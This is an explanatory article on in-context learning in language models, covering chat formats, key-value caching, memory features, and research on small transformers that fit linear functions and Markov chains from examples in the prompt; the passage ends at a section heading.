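# Does a language model build an algorithm from the conversation? In-context learning and the effect of earlier messages on later answers

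## What a model receives in a conversation and what could be built from it

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights stay fixed during an ordinary conversation, but earlier messages can still change later answers. For example, a model given a few sentences sorted under made-up labels will often sort the next sentence the same way, although training never attached any meaning to those labels. Researchers call this in-context learning.

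Researchers disagree about what happens inside the network when this occurs. The network may derive a new rule from the messages, or the messages may only select one of the many patterns it learned in training. A fixed procedure may also process the earlier text again for each answer and build nothing lasting. People who say a model builds an algorithm from a conversation may mean any of these. Distinguishing them starts with the input, because a conversation can affect a reply only through what the network receives.

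### One text with role markers

A chat window shows separate messages from two parties, but the network receives them as a single sequence. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a software library many developers use to run open models, all language models continue a sequence of tokens, including those trained for chat. Software converts the list of messages into such a sequence and adds control tokens that mark where a message begins or ends and which party wrote it. A base model is trained only to predict text; further training on text in the chat format, among other things, turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which acts as an assistant.

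The markers are only a convention of that further training. Two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong set. In many formats, the sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

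For gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI publishes the whole conversation format. It has five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool), ranked in that order for cases where instructions conflict. The models write out a chain of thought before they answer. After the final answer, developers should normally remove the chain of thought from the history and keep only the answer, but they keep it while the model is in the middle of using a tool. So when a user asks a third question in a chat without tools, the model receives its second answer without the reasoning behind it. That reasoning can affect the third answer only through what the second answer says.

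The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next token. It consists of the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the earlier messages and the current one. A user turn is a message from the user, and an assistant turn is a reply from the model.

The network does not store this text between turns. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the service through which developers reach the company's Claude models is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full conversation with each request. A newer option, still in beta, stores the messages on Anthropic's servers instead, but the transcript's role stays the same. Developers may also write the earlier assistant turns themselves, and a plain-text reply written by a developer arrives in the same form as one that Claude produced. Researchers can therefore perform a history edit,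 in which they rerun a conversation with some earlier turns removed or replaced and check whether the later answer changes.

### What the network does with the sequence

A forward pass is one run of the network over the context. Each token first becomes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. In each layer, the network's components read the vector at each position and add something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred passes. The temporary values computed during these passes are called activations, as opposed to weights.

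Only one kind of component moves information from one position to another, the attention head. At each position the head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position gets compared with the keys at all positions up to and including it, and the better the match, the more of that position's value the head copies over. Hugging Face's *Caching* has the formula in matrix form; for a single position $t$ it comes to

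$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{i\le t} w_{ti}\,v_i,\qquad w_{ti}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, key and value vectors and $d$ is the length of a key. If three positions have scaled match scores of 3, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and the head's output is nearly a copy of the first value. The condition $i\le t$ means that no position can draw on tokens that come after it.

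Since later tokens cannot affect earlier positions, the keys and values of past tokens don't need to be recomputed, and software stores them for each layer in a key-value cache. Raschka, who writes tutorials on language models, uses the prompt "Time flies" as an example. The network processes both tokens and stores their keys and values at every layer. If the next token is "fast", the following step takes only that token as input. At each layer, the network compares the token's queries with the stored keys and its own, then adds its key and value to the cache. Without the cache, the network would have to process all three tokens, in principle with the same result.

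The weights and the text therefore fully determine the contents of the cache, which include results the network has computed from the text. In the upper layers, keys and values come from residual-stream vectors that already include the results of attention to earlier messages, so the entry for the last word of a user's correction may carry information about the whole exchange up to that word. If a network infers a rule from a conversation and keeps it from one token to the next, it must store the rule in the cache. Cache entries never change, so a later message cannot revise what the network stored for an earlier one. If a user withdraws a correction, its keys and values remain, and the network has to outweigh them at later positions.

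### What outlasts a session

Providers sometimes keep the cache between requests to save computation. According to *Prompt caching*, Anthropic holds the entries only in working memory and deletes them after a minimum lifetime of five minutes, or an hour at extra cost. Another request can reuse them only if it begins with identical text, and a change at any point invalidates everything cached from that point on. Editing the second message of a conversation therefore makes the network process all the later messages again.

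Once the cache is gone, nothing from the session remains in the model. A later conversation can reflect it only if some program saved information from the first conversation and inserted it into the context of the second, as memory features do. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory feature developed. From April 2024 the assistant could write notes during a chat, mostly on strong cues such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process that composes memories from past chats, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole feature around that process. OpenAI says relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones". Claude's memory works similarly, and according to Anthropic's *How does Claude’s memory work?* it saves individual topics during the chat. The weights are the same for every user, though users may well feel that the model has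 got to know them.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use personal chats to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on, so a conversation could eventually affect the weights of a future model. This training does not affect the session in progress. Memory features matter more to anyone who runs experiments in a consumer product, because a "new" chat may include information from earlier chats. The sources that ChatGPT can list under a reply may not include everything that influenced the reply. It is safer to run experiments in a temporary chat with personalisation off, or through a developer's interface.

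### In-context learning, narrow and wide

In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) credit in-context learning to the 2020 paper in which Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 prompts that contained a description of a task, some demonstrations of it, or both. A prompt might list a few English words with their French translations, for example, and end with an English word alone. GPT-3 continued the text, and on many tasks it did better with more demonstrations, with no update to its weights. Brown and colleagues used the new term "in-context learning" for whatever happens within the sequence. They explicitly left open whether the model learns a task from scratch at that moment or recognises one from its training.

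Gan and colleagues also list in-context learning among the abilities that smaller models lack. That is a fair description of general text predictors in 2020, but not of all small models, since researchers have produced in-context learning in very small networks by training them for it.

The term has since widened to cover instructions, documents pasted into a prompt and the course of a dialogue. Some writers also count any gain in next-token prediction that comes from having more text, which makes in-context learning hard to distinguish from having an input at all. Here it means a change in how a model performs a task that comes from its context, with no change to its weights, which is a sense between the original and the broadest. One can test for such a change by asking the same final question with and without the earlier material and comparing the model's performance.

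The definition covers two different processes, task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the context to identify a task or pattern it already learned in training. For example, two film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" are enough to indicate that the task is to judge sentiment, which the model could already do. In task learning, the model picks up a mapping from the context that it did not learn in training, as when the labels are nonsense words and only the pairings show which label goes with which sentence. Assigning labels to the examples at random can help distinguish the two processes. This may barely reduce accuracy if the model only recognises the task, because the reviews and the familiar label words still indicate what the task is, but a model that relies on the pairings no longer has a mapping to learn.

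Many tasks are neither entirely familiar to a model nor entirely new. For example, a prompt might use examples to show that each country should be mapped to the second letter of its capital. That exact task may never have appeared in the model's training data, but capitals and spelling did. Whether combining them counts as a new task is partly a matter of definition. It is more useful to ask how complex these combinations can get before performance breaks down.

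### Two readings of "internal algorithm"

If a model follows a pattern that exists only in the conversation, it may have built an internal algorithm. "Built an internal algorithm" can mean two things, and each requires different evidence.

On the first reading, the algorithm is a procedure that training put in the weights, and the conversation supplies its data but builds no part of it. A spreadsheet's line-fitting function is similar, since somebody wrote it long ago and it works on whatever numbers a user types in. The procedure in a trained network might be as simple as "find the earlier passage that resembles this one and copy what came next", or as elaborate as a form of gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction used in training itself.

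On the second reading, the algorithm is the product: a rule inferred from the conversation and held in activations, as the slope and intercept are the product of the line-fitting function. Some notation helps here. Write the reply as $F_\theta(C,x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $C$ for the earlier conversation and $x$ for the current message. The first reading is a claim about $F_\theta$. The second is that the reply depends on the conversation through some compact state $r(C)$:

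$$F_\theta(C,x)\approx G_\theta\big(r(C),\,x\big)\quad\text{for a wide range of } x.$$

Here $G_\theta$ is the part of the network's computation that applies the state to the current message. The equation is informative only if $r(C)$ is compact. If $r(C)$ could be the entire key-value cache, the equation would hold trivially for every transformer, and also for a network that looks up the nearest earlier example each time and has no rule. When a model fits a line, $r(C)$ might be two numbers, such as the slope and intercept. Two conversations with entirely different examples of the same line should then produce the same state and the same answer to every new question.

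To support the first reading, a researcher needs to show that the same components do the same job across many conversations with different content, and that the outputs match those of the proposed procedure, including its mistakes. To support the second, they need to find the state, show that it varies with the rule rather than with the wording of the examples, and show that inserting it into a run without examples is enough to make the model apply the rule to inputs that were not in the conversation. Both readings can be true, and the second depends partly on the first, because something in the weights has to infer the rule. The first does not depend on the second, so evidence for a general procedure is not evidence that the procedure produces a state that represents the rule.

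Neither reading tells us whether the model has learned anything new. A compact state could encode a rule the model inferred from the conversation, or it could do little more than identify a task the model learned in training.

### A museum label and its rival explanations

This invented chat illustrates the competing explanations. A museum employee asks an assistant when a painter was born, and the assistant answers "March 5, 1881". The employee writes back "5 March 1881", and the assistant repeats the date in that form. The same thing happens with a second painter. Then the employee asks when a canvas was finished and how tall it is, and the assistant answers that it was finished on 7 June 1926 and is 183 centimetres tall.

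The assistant appears to have learned from the corrections, and perhaps it has, but there are other possible explanations. The last question alone might have produced the same reply, since museum catalogues often use day-first dates and centimetres. The network may instead use the corrections as instructions, looking them up when it writes a date. The user's messages may also have had little effect, because the transcript contains two dates the assistant has already repaired, and a network trained to continue text tends to continue a series. A memory feature may also have inserted a note that the user lives in Leeds, which could lead to the same date format and units.

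The centimetres are more surprising, because nobody had mentioned units. If the conversation history did produce them, task recognition is the likely explanation. Day-first dates make it more likely that the writer is British or European, and such writers mostly use metric units in the training text.

The simplest evidence is the pattern of outputs. A researcher can run the conversation many times, vary the number and kind of corrections, and record how often day-first dates appear. This can show that the context matters and how steeply its effect grows. It can also rule out a proposed procedure that would produce different answers or errors, but it cannot distinguish between procedures that give the same answers in every case tested. In the museum chat, it cannot show that the model learned the task rather than recognized a familiar format, because day-first dates are common in training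 text. Recognition would be a much weaker explanation if the employee had insisted on an order that nobody uses, with the year in the middle, and the assistant had then applied it to new dates.

Editing the conversation history addresses the narrower question of which earlier text affected the date format. The table lists what each explanation of the format predicts if no other explanation applies. The first edit replaces each correction with a neutral request to repeat the date. The second changes the corrected dates back to the American order.

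| Source of the day-first format | Corrections replaced | Repaired dates reversed | Last question in an empty chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message alone | stays | stays | stays |
| User's corrections | goes | stays | goes |
| Assistant's repaired dates | stays | goes | goes |
| Memory note | stays | stays | stays only if memory is on |

Real results are matters of degree, and researchers often state them in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two alternatives, measured in nats. Suppose the two date formats are equally likely in an empty chat, so the log-odds are zero. If the full history raises the day-first format to 90 per cent against 10, the log-odds become ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. If replacing the corrections lowers it to 75 against 25, the log-odds become ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, so that edit has removed half of the effect.

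The corrections may not account for half of the effect in general. If the corrections and the repaired dates are each enough to maintain the format, it will survive either edit alone, and only removing both will show that the history mattered. An edit may also change more than intended. Deleting turns shortens the context, and reversing a date leaves an unusual text in which the assistant ignores what the user just asked for. Neutral replacements of similar length help with the first problem but do little for the second. Even a clean result only locates the cause in the transcript and doesn't show what the network does with it.

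Researchers test how activations affect an answer by changing them. In the standard technique, called patching, they run the network on two slightly different prompts, copy an activation from one run into the corresponding place in the other, and see whether the output changes. One prompt could be the museum chat as it stands, and the other the same chat with corrections that confirm the American order. If copying a single vector from the first run into the second makes the next date day-first, that vector carries enough information to set the format. If it also works in a chat that contains no dates, and for many kinds of request, there is a serious case that the model has inferred a compact state. If switching off a particular attention head in hundreds of unrelated chats stops the model from following corrections of any kind, that would instead suggest a general procedure in the weights.

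Patching can put the network in a state that no real text would produce. When one component is disabled, others sometimes compensate, so a head that normally matters appears unimportant. Even if a second program can read the date format from the activations, that does not show that the network uses it. The largest restriction is that patching requires access to the inside of the model, and the companies behind the leading assistants sell access only to the outputs. Outside researchers who study those assistants therefore have to rely on output patterns and history edits, and most of what they know about activations comes from smaller models with public weights.

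## Small transformers that fit a line from examples in the prompt

The strongest evidence that a transformer can run a learning algorithm during a forward pass comes from small networks trained only on sequences of numbers, not text. Researchers train these networks from scratch, so they know exactly which patterns the training contained, something nobody knows for a model trained on much of the internet.

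### A new function in every prompt

This research follows the design of *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). For each training prompt, Garg and colleagues drew a new set of 20 random numbers as the coefficients $w$ of a linear function. They drew a series of random inputs $x_i$, each a list of 20 numbers, and calculated an output $y_i=w\cdot x_i$ for each. With one coefficient instead of 20, this function is a straight line through the origin with slope $w$. The network received the inputs and outputs in turn and had to predict each output from its input and the pairs before it.

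The network had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, which is very small for a GPT-type transformer. Training took 500,000 steps with 64 prompts each, so it covered 32 million functions. Garg and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the network on new functions. The prompt always gave the true output after each input, so the network's own earlier answers never entered its context. The experiments therefore tested how a model uses examples that someone else supplies, as a user does with corrections, but not how it responds to its own earlier replies.

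Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, describe this kind of training as learning a learning algorithm. They point out that least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error, would also count as an in-context learner, since it takes examples and a new input and returns a prediction. Unlike least squares, which a person worked out, the network's procedure was found by training.

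Least squares is also the natural baseline. With 20 coefficients, 20 noise-free examples determine the function completely, so least squares makes no error. The network's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Averaging the outputs of the nearest examples gave far larger errors.

The network could not have done this by recalling functions from its training. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among 32 million stored sets of coefficients would leave an error of about 0.2. They also trained a network on only 10,000 functions, and it did almost as well as the original, even though the best match among those functions would leave an error of about 0.5. The variety of functions in training does still affect what a network learns.

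They then gave the original network prompts unlike those in its training. Least squares would have made no error in any of these tests.

| Prompt | Squared error after 40 examples |
|---|---|
| As in training | 0.0006 |
| Examples all share one pattern of plus and minus signs, the final input usually has another | 0.004 |
| Coefficients three times as large | 0.028 |
| Inputs one third as large | 0.30 |
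| Inputs three times as large | 0.58 |

The second row is evidence against any lookup of similar examples, because the final input lies far from all of them. The last two rows show that the network had learned something that agrees with least squares only for inputs of roughly the usual size. This was not textbook least squares, which works equally well at any scale.

Garg and colleagues also trained networks on functions harder than lines, including random decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. After 100 examples the network's error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard program for fitting trees. XGBoost's error was 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, the only part that affected the output. The network had an advantage because it was trained entirely on trees of this kind. Still, there was no textbook method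 for it to reproduce, because nobody has a good general understanding of how to learn such trees efficiently.

### Least squares, mistakes included

If a network runs a particular procedure, it should also make that procedure's mistakes. Garg and colleagues in effect tested this when they added noise to the outputs. Least squares does worst when the number of examples is close to the number of coefficients, because it can then fit the noise exactly. The network's error rose at the same point. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, handles noisy data better, but the network had trained on noiseless prompts, where the penalty would not have helped.

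Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, did train networks on noisy prompts. The networks behaved like ridge regression, and at every noise level the penalty that best described them was the one statistical theory recommends. In both studies, training determined how the network handled noise, and the examples in the prompt supplied only the data. We would expect this if "internal algorithm" means a procedure in the weights, which is the first reading of the term.

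Akyürek and colleagues also tested prompts with too few examples to determine the function. With eight coefficients and five examples, infinitely many functions fit perfectly, and the least-squares solution is by convention the one with the smallest coefficients. The predictions of their largest networks closely matched those of least squares, with a squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples.

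Among the smaller networks, those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, even on noiseless data. Those with a single layer were closest to one step of gradient descent, though Akyürek and colleagues add that the match was poor in absolute terms. So the popular summary that transformers learn in context by gradient descent fits even these toy networks rather badly. The deeper networks give the answer that gradient descent would reach after many steps, but other methods also reach that answer.

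The second reading also requires a compact state that represents the inferred rule. The network's outputs provide good evidence for one. When Garg and colleagues kept the examples fixed and varied only the final input, the network's answers fell nearly on a straight line with the correct slope until the input became much larger than usual. Twenty numbers were therefore enough to summarise what the network had taken from the prompt, at least within that range.

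Akyürek and colleagues trained a second, small network, called a probe, to read the least-squares coefficients from the activations. The probe succeeded deep in the network, at around layer 12. An intermediate quantity, the sum of each input multiplied by its output, was readable at around layer 7. A textbook calculation would produce the two in the same order. But the probe had to be nonlinear to work well, and its success does not prove that the network uses the values the probe reads. Neither group took the coefficients from one prompt and inserted them into a run without examples, which would have been the decisive test.

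### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

How could a network with fixed weights fit a line at all? The simplest known answer uses a single attention head and some algebra.

Gradient descent starts with a guess and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Take a line through the origin with slope $w$, and let the loss be half the summed squared error:

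$$L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i (w x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \frac{dL}{dw}=\sum_i (w x_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

One step of size $\eta$ from a starting slope $w_0$ gives $w_1=w_0+\eta\sum_i (y_i-w_0x_i)\,x_i$. The prediction for a new input $x$ is then

$$w_1x=w_0x+\sum_i \eta\,(y_i-w_0x_i)\,(x_i\,x).$$

Linear attention omits the exponential and the division that turn match scores into weights adding up to one. Its output is $\sum_i (q\cdot k_i)\,v_i$. If the query is $q=x$, the keys are $k_i=x_i$ and the values are $v_i=\eta(y_i-w_0x_i)$, the output equals the sum in the prediction. The remaining term, $w_0x$, can come from the residual stream. A head computes its queries, keys and values by multiplying the vector at each position by fixed matrices, so if that vector contains $x_i$ and $y_i$, suitable matrices will produce all three.

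The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) lie on a line with slope 2. If gradient descent starts from slope 0 with a step size of 0.1, the gradient is $-(2\times1+4\times2)=-10$, so one step raises the slope to 1, and the prediction at $x=3$ is 3. In the attention layer, the values are 0.2 and 0.4 and the match scores are $1\times3=3$ and $2\times3=6$. The output is $3\times0.2+6\times0.4=3$, which equals the prediction after the gradient step.

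With a slope of 1, the errors on the examples are still 1 and 2. The gradient is now −5, so a second step gives a slope of 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5. Least squares gives a slope of $10/5=2$ and a prediction of 6. Each further step here halves the remaining distance, so one step falls well short of the full solution. With a step size of 0.2, the first step would have given a prediction of 6, and training can adjust the step size because it is part of the weights.

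Gradient descent first computes the new slope, $0.2\times1+0.4\times2=1$, and then multiplies it by the query, 3. The attention layer multiplies each key by the query before adding, so it also arrives at 3, but the new slope appears nowhere in its activations. A network can therefore give exactly the answers of a learning algorithm without storing the rule that the algorithm would have learned, so evidence for the first reading does not establish the second.

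A second layer can perform a second step if the positions of the two examples now contain the remaining errors, 1 and 2. It adds $0.1\times(1\times1\times3+2\times2\times3)=1.5$, for a total of 4.5. Computing these errors requires every example to attend to all the others, but in a GPT-type transformer no position can attend to later ones. The first example then attends only to itself, so its remaining error is 1.8 instead of 1, and the final prediction is 4.74 instead of 4.5. In this construction, the equivalence is therefore only approximate with more than one step.

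Ordinary attention complicates this further because its weights are positive and add up to one. With values of 0.2 and 0.4, its output must lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and other components would have to rescale it to get close to 3. Akyürek and colleagues proved that an ordinary transformer can still carry out a step of gradient descent in a fixed number of layers if it combines attention with its other components. Their second construction, which updates a ridge solution one example at a time, needs vectors whose length grows with the square of the number of coefficients. Their trained networks came close to ridge regression with much shorter vectors, 16 numbers for eight coefficients and 32 for sixteen, so the networks probably used a different method that needs less space.

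Such constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) credits von Oswald and colleagues (2023) with showing that transformers with linear attention learned to perform updates analogous to gradient descent when trained on in-context tasks. It also credits Zhang, Frei and Bartlett with proving that training converges to the optimum for linear regression in this simplified setting.

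### Context as a change of weights

Dherin and colleagues make a broader claim, which does not depend on linear attention or on prompts made of examples. In each layer of a transformer, the output of attention goes into a small feed-forward network, which processes every position separately and begins by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$. They claim that adding context to a prompt has the same effect as leaving the context out and changing $W$.

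Let $C$ be the full context, $Y$ the part to leave out and $x$ the current token. Write $A(C,x)$ for the attention output with the full context and $A(C\setminus Y,x)$ for the output without $Y$. In the version revised in June 2026, the change is

$$\Delta_xW(Y)=\frac{\big(W\,\delta A_x(Y)\big)\,A(C\setminus Y,x)^{T}}{\lVert A(C\setminus Y,x)\rVert^{2}},\qquad \delta A_x(Y)=A(C,x)-A(C\setminus Y,x),$$

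provided that $A(C\setminus Y,x)$ is not zero. To check it, write $a$ for $A(C\setminus Y,x)$ and $\delta$ for $\delta A_x(Y)$:

$$(W+\Delta_xW)\,a=Wa+W\delta\,\frac{a^{T}a}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}=W(a+\delta)=W\,A(C,x).$$

The multiplication therefore gives the same result as it did with the full context, and so do the later steps of the feed-forward network. The change has rank one, meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row, and it is the smallest change to the matrix that gives this result. For example, let $W$ be the row $(1,2)$, and suppose that the context changes the attention output from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The original matrix gives 3 with the context and 1 without it. The formula changes $W$ to $(3,2)$, which gives 3 without the context.

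Real transformers also add each layer's input to its output, so the equivalence also requires changing a constant term. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended an earlier version of the result to every position and every layer of such networks. Dherin and colleagues checked their own formulas in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The two computations differed by about a millionth, which is expected because the equivalence is exact apart from rounding.

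The algebra uses nothing about learning, so it doesn't show that a transformer retrains itself as it reads. In the general form that Innocenti and Achour give, the change is $W(g-f)f^{T}/\lVert f\rVert^{2}$, where $f$ is the input to the feed-forward network without context and $g$ is the input with it. The formula works for almost any two vectors, wherever they came from. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds for any prompt, even one without a task, and for an untrained network. Calculating the change also requires running the attention layer with the full context first, so the formula restates the effect of the context without explaining how the network produced it.

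The same goes for their second result, that the changes build up token by token as a form of gradient descent. As they remark, one can write any sequence of additive changes as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss. This is informative only if the loss is meaningful, and they show that it is in one special case. With linear attention and well-chosen weights, the loss becomes the ordinary squared error on the examples, and the change equals one full step of gradient descent, as in the two-point calculation above.

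Their experiments bear more directly on learning than the identity does. In a transformer trained on linear regression, they compared the weight changes implied by the identity with those from actually training the feed-forward weights on the same examples. The two sets of changes reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. The algebra does not guarantee this similarity, but the finding applies to a network that had already learned to do regression.

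The subscript $x$ in the formula means that the change depends on the current token, so each new token needs a new change. This matters for the second reading, because a rule inferred from the conversation should stay the same when the question changes. Dherin and colleagues therefore looked for a single fixed change that would work for all questions about a given set of examples. They fitted it to up to 100 sample questions and tested it on 100 others. In a one-layer network trained on linear regression, the fixed change was nearly as accurate as the full prompt. It is closer to a compact state than the exact formula is. The experiment did not test whether a fixed change could replace the earlier messages of an ordinary conversation, and Innocenti and Achour leave models trained on language to future work.

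### From regression networks to language models

In MIT CSAIL's *Solving a machine-learning mystery*, an article for general readers, Akyürek suggests that small models inside a large language model could explain almost all the learning phenomena seen in such models. But the network he had studied was trained only on regression, while a language model learns to predict text, in which lists of random inputs with their exact linear outputs must be very rare. Garg and colleagues were more careful and left open how much of this learning occurs in large language models.

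According to Dherin and colleagues, Dai and colleagues (2023) derived the link with gradient descent for linear attention, tested large GPT models on language tasks, and concluded that in-context learning works as implicit fine-tuning, as if the examples had trained the model a little further. In the position paper *Do pretrained transformers learn in-context by gradient descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) objected that in-context learning and gradient descent behave differently in pretrained models. The later experiments by Dherin and colleagues do not answer this objection, because they all use networks trained on linear regression.

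The objection counts against the claim that examples in a prompt act like further training of the language model. That claim is wrong if the model behaves differently from one trained further on those examples. For instance, a full step of gradient descent adds up all the examples, so shuffling them should not change the answer. A model that fails such tests could still fit a small function within its activations by some other method, as the deeper regression networks seem to do.

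Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tested whether pretrained models can fit functions. They mainly used three open-weight Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. They sampled 200 functions from four families of random curves, two rough and two smooth, and did the same for functions of two, three and four inputs. In the prompt, they told the model it was a number predictor, listed up to 49 noisy input-output pairs as text and ended with a new input. They compared the models with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method with close to the lowest possible error on such curves, and with a nearest-neighbour rule that copies the output of the closest example.

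The Qwen models' errors fell as the number of examples grew. These errors were generally close to those of Gaussian process regression and well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule. The two larger models did better than the smallest but did not differ significantly from each other. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models fit functions and don't merely recall earlier pairs.

But beating the nearest-neighbour rule is weak evidence for this. Akata and colleagues give 0.001 as the variance of both the functions and the noise. With those values, answering zero every time would give an average error of about 0.036. The nearest-neighbour rule cannot do better even when it finds an example right next to the new input, because it copies that example's noise. Knowing the function perfectly would reduce the error only to about 0.025. The closeness to Gaussian process regression is therefore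 the result that matters, and it does not hold for every family of models. Among the Llama models, only the one with 70 billion weights occasionally beat the nearest-neighbour rule. The Mistral models did very poorly, and the larger of the two seemed much worse than the smaller.

Akata and colleagues also added small matrices to the 8-billion-weight Qwen model and trained them on prompts with smooth functions. This training actually changed the model's weights, by a low-rank update. On new functions, the model's errors moved towards those of Gaussian process regression, so it inferred something different from the same kind of examples. This fits the first reading, in which at least part of the inference procedure is in the weights. The experiment doesn't identify the procedure. Akata and colleagues did not test for gradient descent, or trace the computation through the activations as other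 researchers have done for simpler labelling tasks. They also say it is not yet clear how their results apply to a model's interaction with a user.

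## Recalling a trained pattern or working out a new one

Training almost never gave the regression networks the same function twice, so memorising functions would have helped them little. Formats, genres and rules do recur in text, so a language model can often do well by recognising a familiar pattern. Researchers have recreated both situations by training small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random sources and varying the size of the set. A network can memorise all the sources if there are few of them, but may do better to estimate each source from the context if there are many.

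### Two learners and one context

Most of these experiments use Markov chains as sources. A Markov chain produces a series of symbols in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Suppose the symbols are A and B, and training contained only two chains, equally common. One repeats the current symbol with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.5. The context is now ABABAB, which has five steps and no repeats.

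A learner limited to the two chains works out which of them probably produced the context. The first would alternate five times in a row with probability $0.1^5=0.00001$, the second with probability $0.5^5=0.03125$. Bayes' rule weights each chain by how well it predicted the data, which leaves the first with a probability of about 0.0003. The learner's prediction for a repeat averages the two chains with these weights:

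$$0.0003\times0.9+0.9997\times0.5\approx0.50.$$

A second learner has no stored chains and counts repeats and alternations instead. It adds one to each count so that an event that hasn't happened yet still gets a nonzero probability. Its prediction is $(0+1)/(5+2)=1/7$, or about 0.14.

| Context | Repeat predicted by the learner with two chains | Repeat predicted by the learner that counts |
|---|---|---|
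| Five repeats | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Five alternations | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Fifty alternations | 0.50 | 0.02 |

After five repeats, the two predictions are too close to tell the learners apart. The predictions differ clearly when the context comes from a source unlike those in training. Even after fifty alternations, the first learner's prediction is still 0.50, because more evidence can only improve its choice among the chains it already has.

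The first learner illustrates an influential theory of in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the ability can emerge because training documents are coherent over long stretches. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the hidden concept behind each one, and at test time it infers the concept that the examples in a prompt share. Networks they trained on their own synthetic text learned in context and, like large models, were sensitive to the order of the examples. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) analysed a similar setting mathematically in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* and concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than about learning it.

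But the counting learner is Bayesian too. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, 1/7, if every repeat probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. So calling in-context learning Bayesian doesn't settle whether a model recognises a trained pattern or learns a new one. That depends on the model's prior, which is the set of possibilities it starts with and the probability it gives each.

Large models may not be Bayesian in either sense. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert guesses for statistical models, cites evidence from other researchers that large models violate the martingale property. This property says that when the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's next prediction must on average equal its current one, whatever its prior. The learner that counts satisfies it. Its predicted probability of a repeat rises from 1/7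 to 2/8 after a repeat and falls to 1/8 after an alternation, so its expected next prediction is $\tfrac17\times\tfrac28+\tfrac67\times\tfrac18=\tfrac17$.

### Four strategies in one small network

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sets of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains. Each chain had ten symbols and its own random table of 100 probabilities, one for each ordered pair of symbols. For every training sequence, they picked a chain from the set and drew 512 symbols from it. They tested the networks on chains from the set and on new random ones. The networks' own predictions never entered their context.

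They identified four strategies the network could use. It could recall stored chains, weighting each by how well it fitted the context, or estimate a new chain from the context alone. Either way, it could use only the frequency of each symbol or also which symbol follows which. Estimating a new chain from pairs works like the learner that counts, but keeps separate counts for each current symbol. After ABABAB it would predict another B with probability 1/4, instead of the earlier learner's 1/7, because only two of the five steps start from B.

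Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the strategies apart. They shuffled the context, which removes the information about pairs but leaves the frequencies unchanged. They also gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of fresh chains. If the network relies on recall, its predictions should be closer to the training chains.

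After 839 training steps, networks trained on few chains did well on those chains and badly on new ones. The error on new chains dropped abruptly at 64 training chains, and beyond that it was almost the same as the error on the training chains. With 128 chains, both errors fell sharply at around step 600, but with further training the error on new chains began to rise again. The network was returning to recall, which gives a lower error on the training chains. Park and colleagues could reconstruct the stored probability tables from the network's feed-forward neurons after the return to recall, but not while it was estimating from pairs.

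A network with vectors four times as long needed 1,024 training chains instead of 64 before estimation from pairs took over, presumably because a larger network can store more chains. With only two symbols, as in the worked example, a chain is so easy to store that even training on 2,048 of them almost never led to estimation from pairs.

A network can use several strategies at once. A weighted average of the four strategies reproduced the network's predictions almost perfectly. Park and colleagues fitted the weights on training chains alone, and the same weights predicted how the error on new chains would rise and fall during training. A model's answer can therefore be partly recognition and partly learning, and a test that allows only one of the two would misdescribe such an answer.

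### Why longer training can bring recall back

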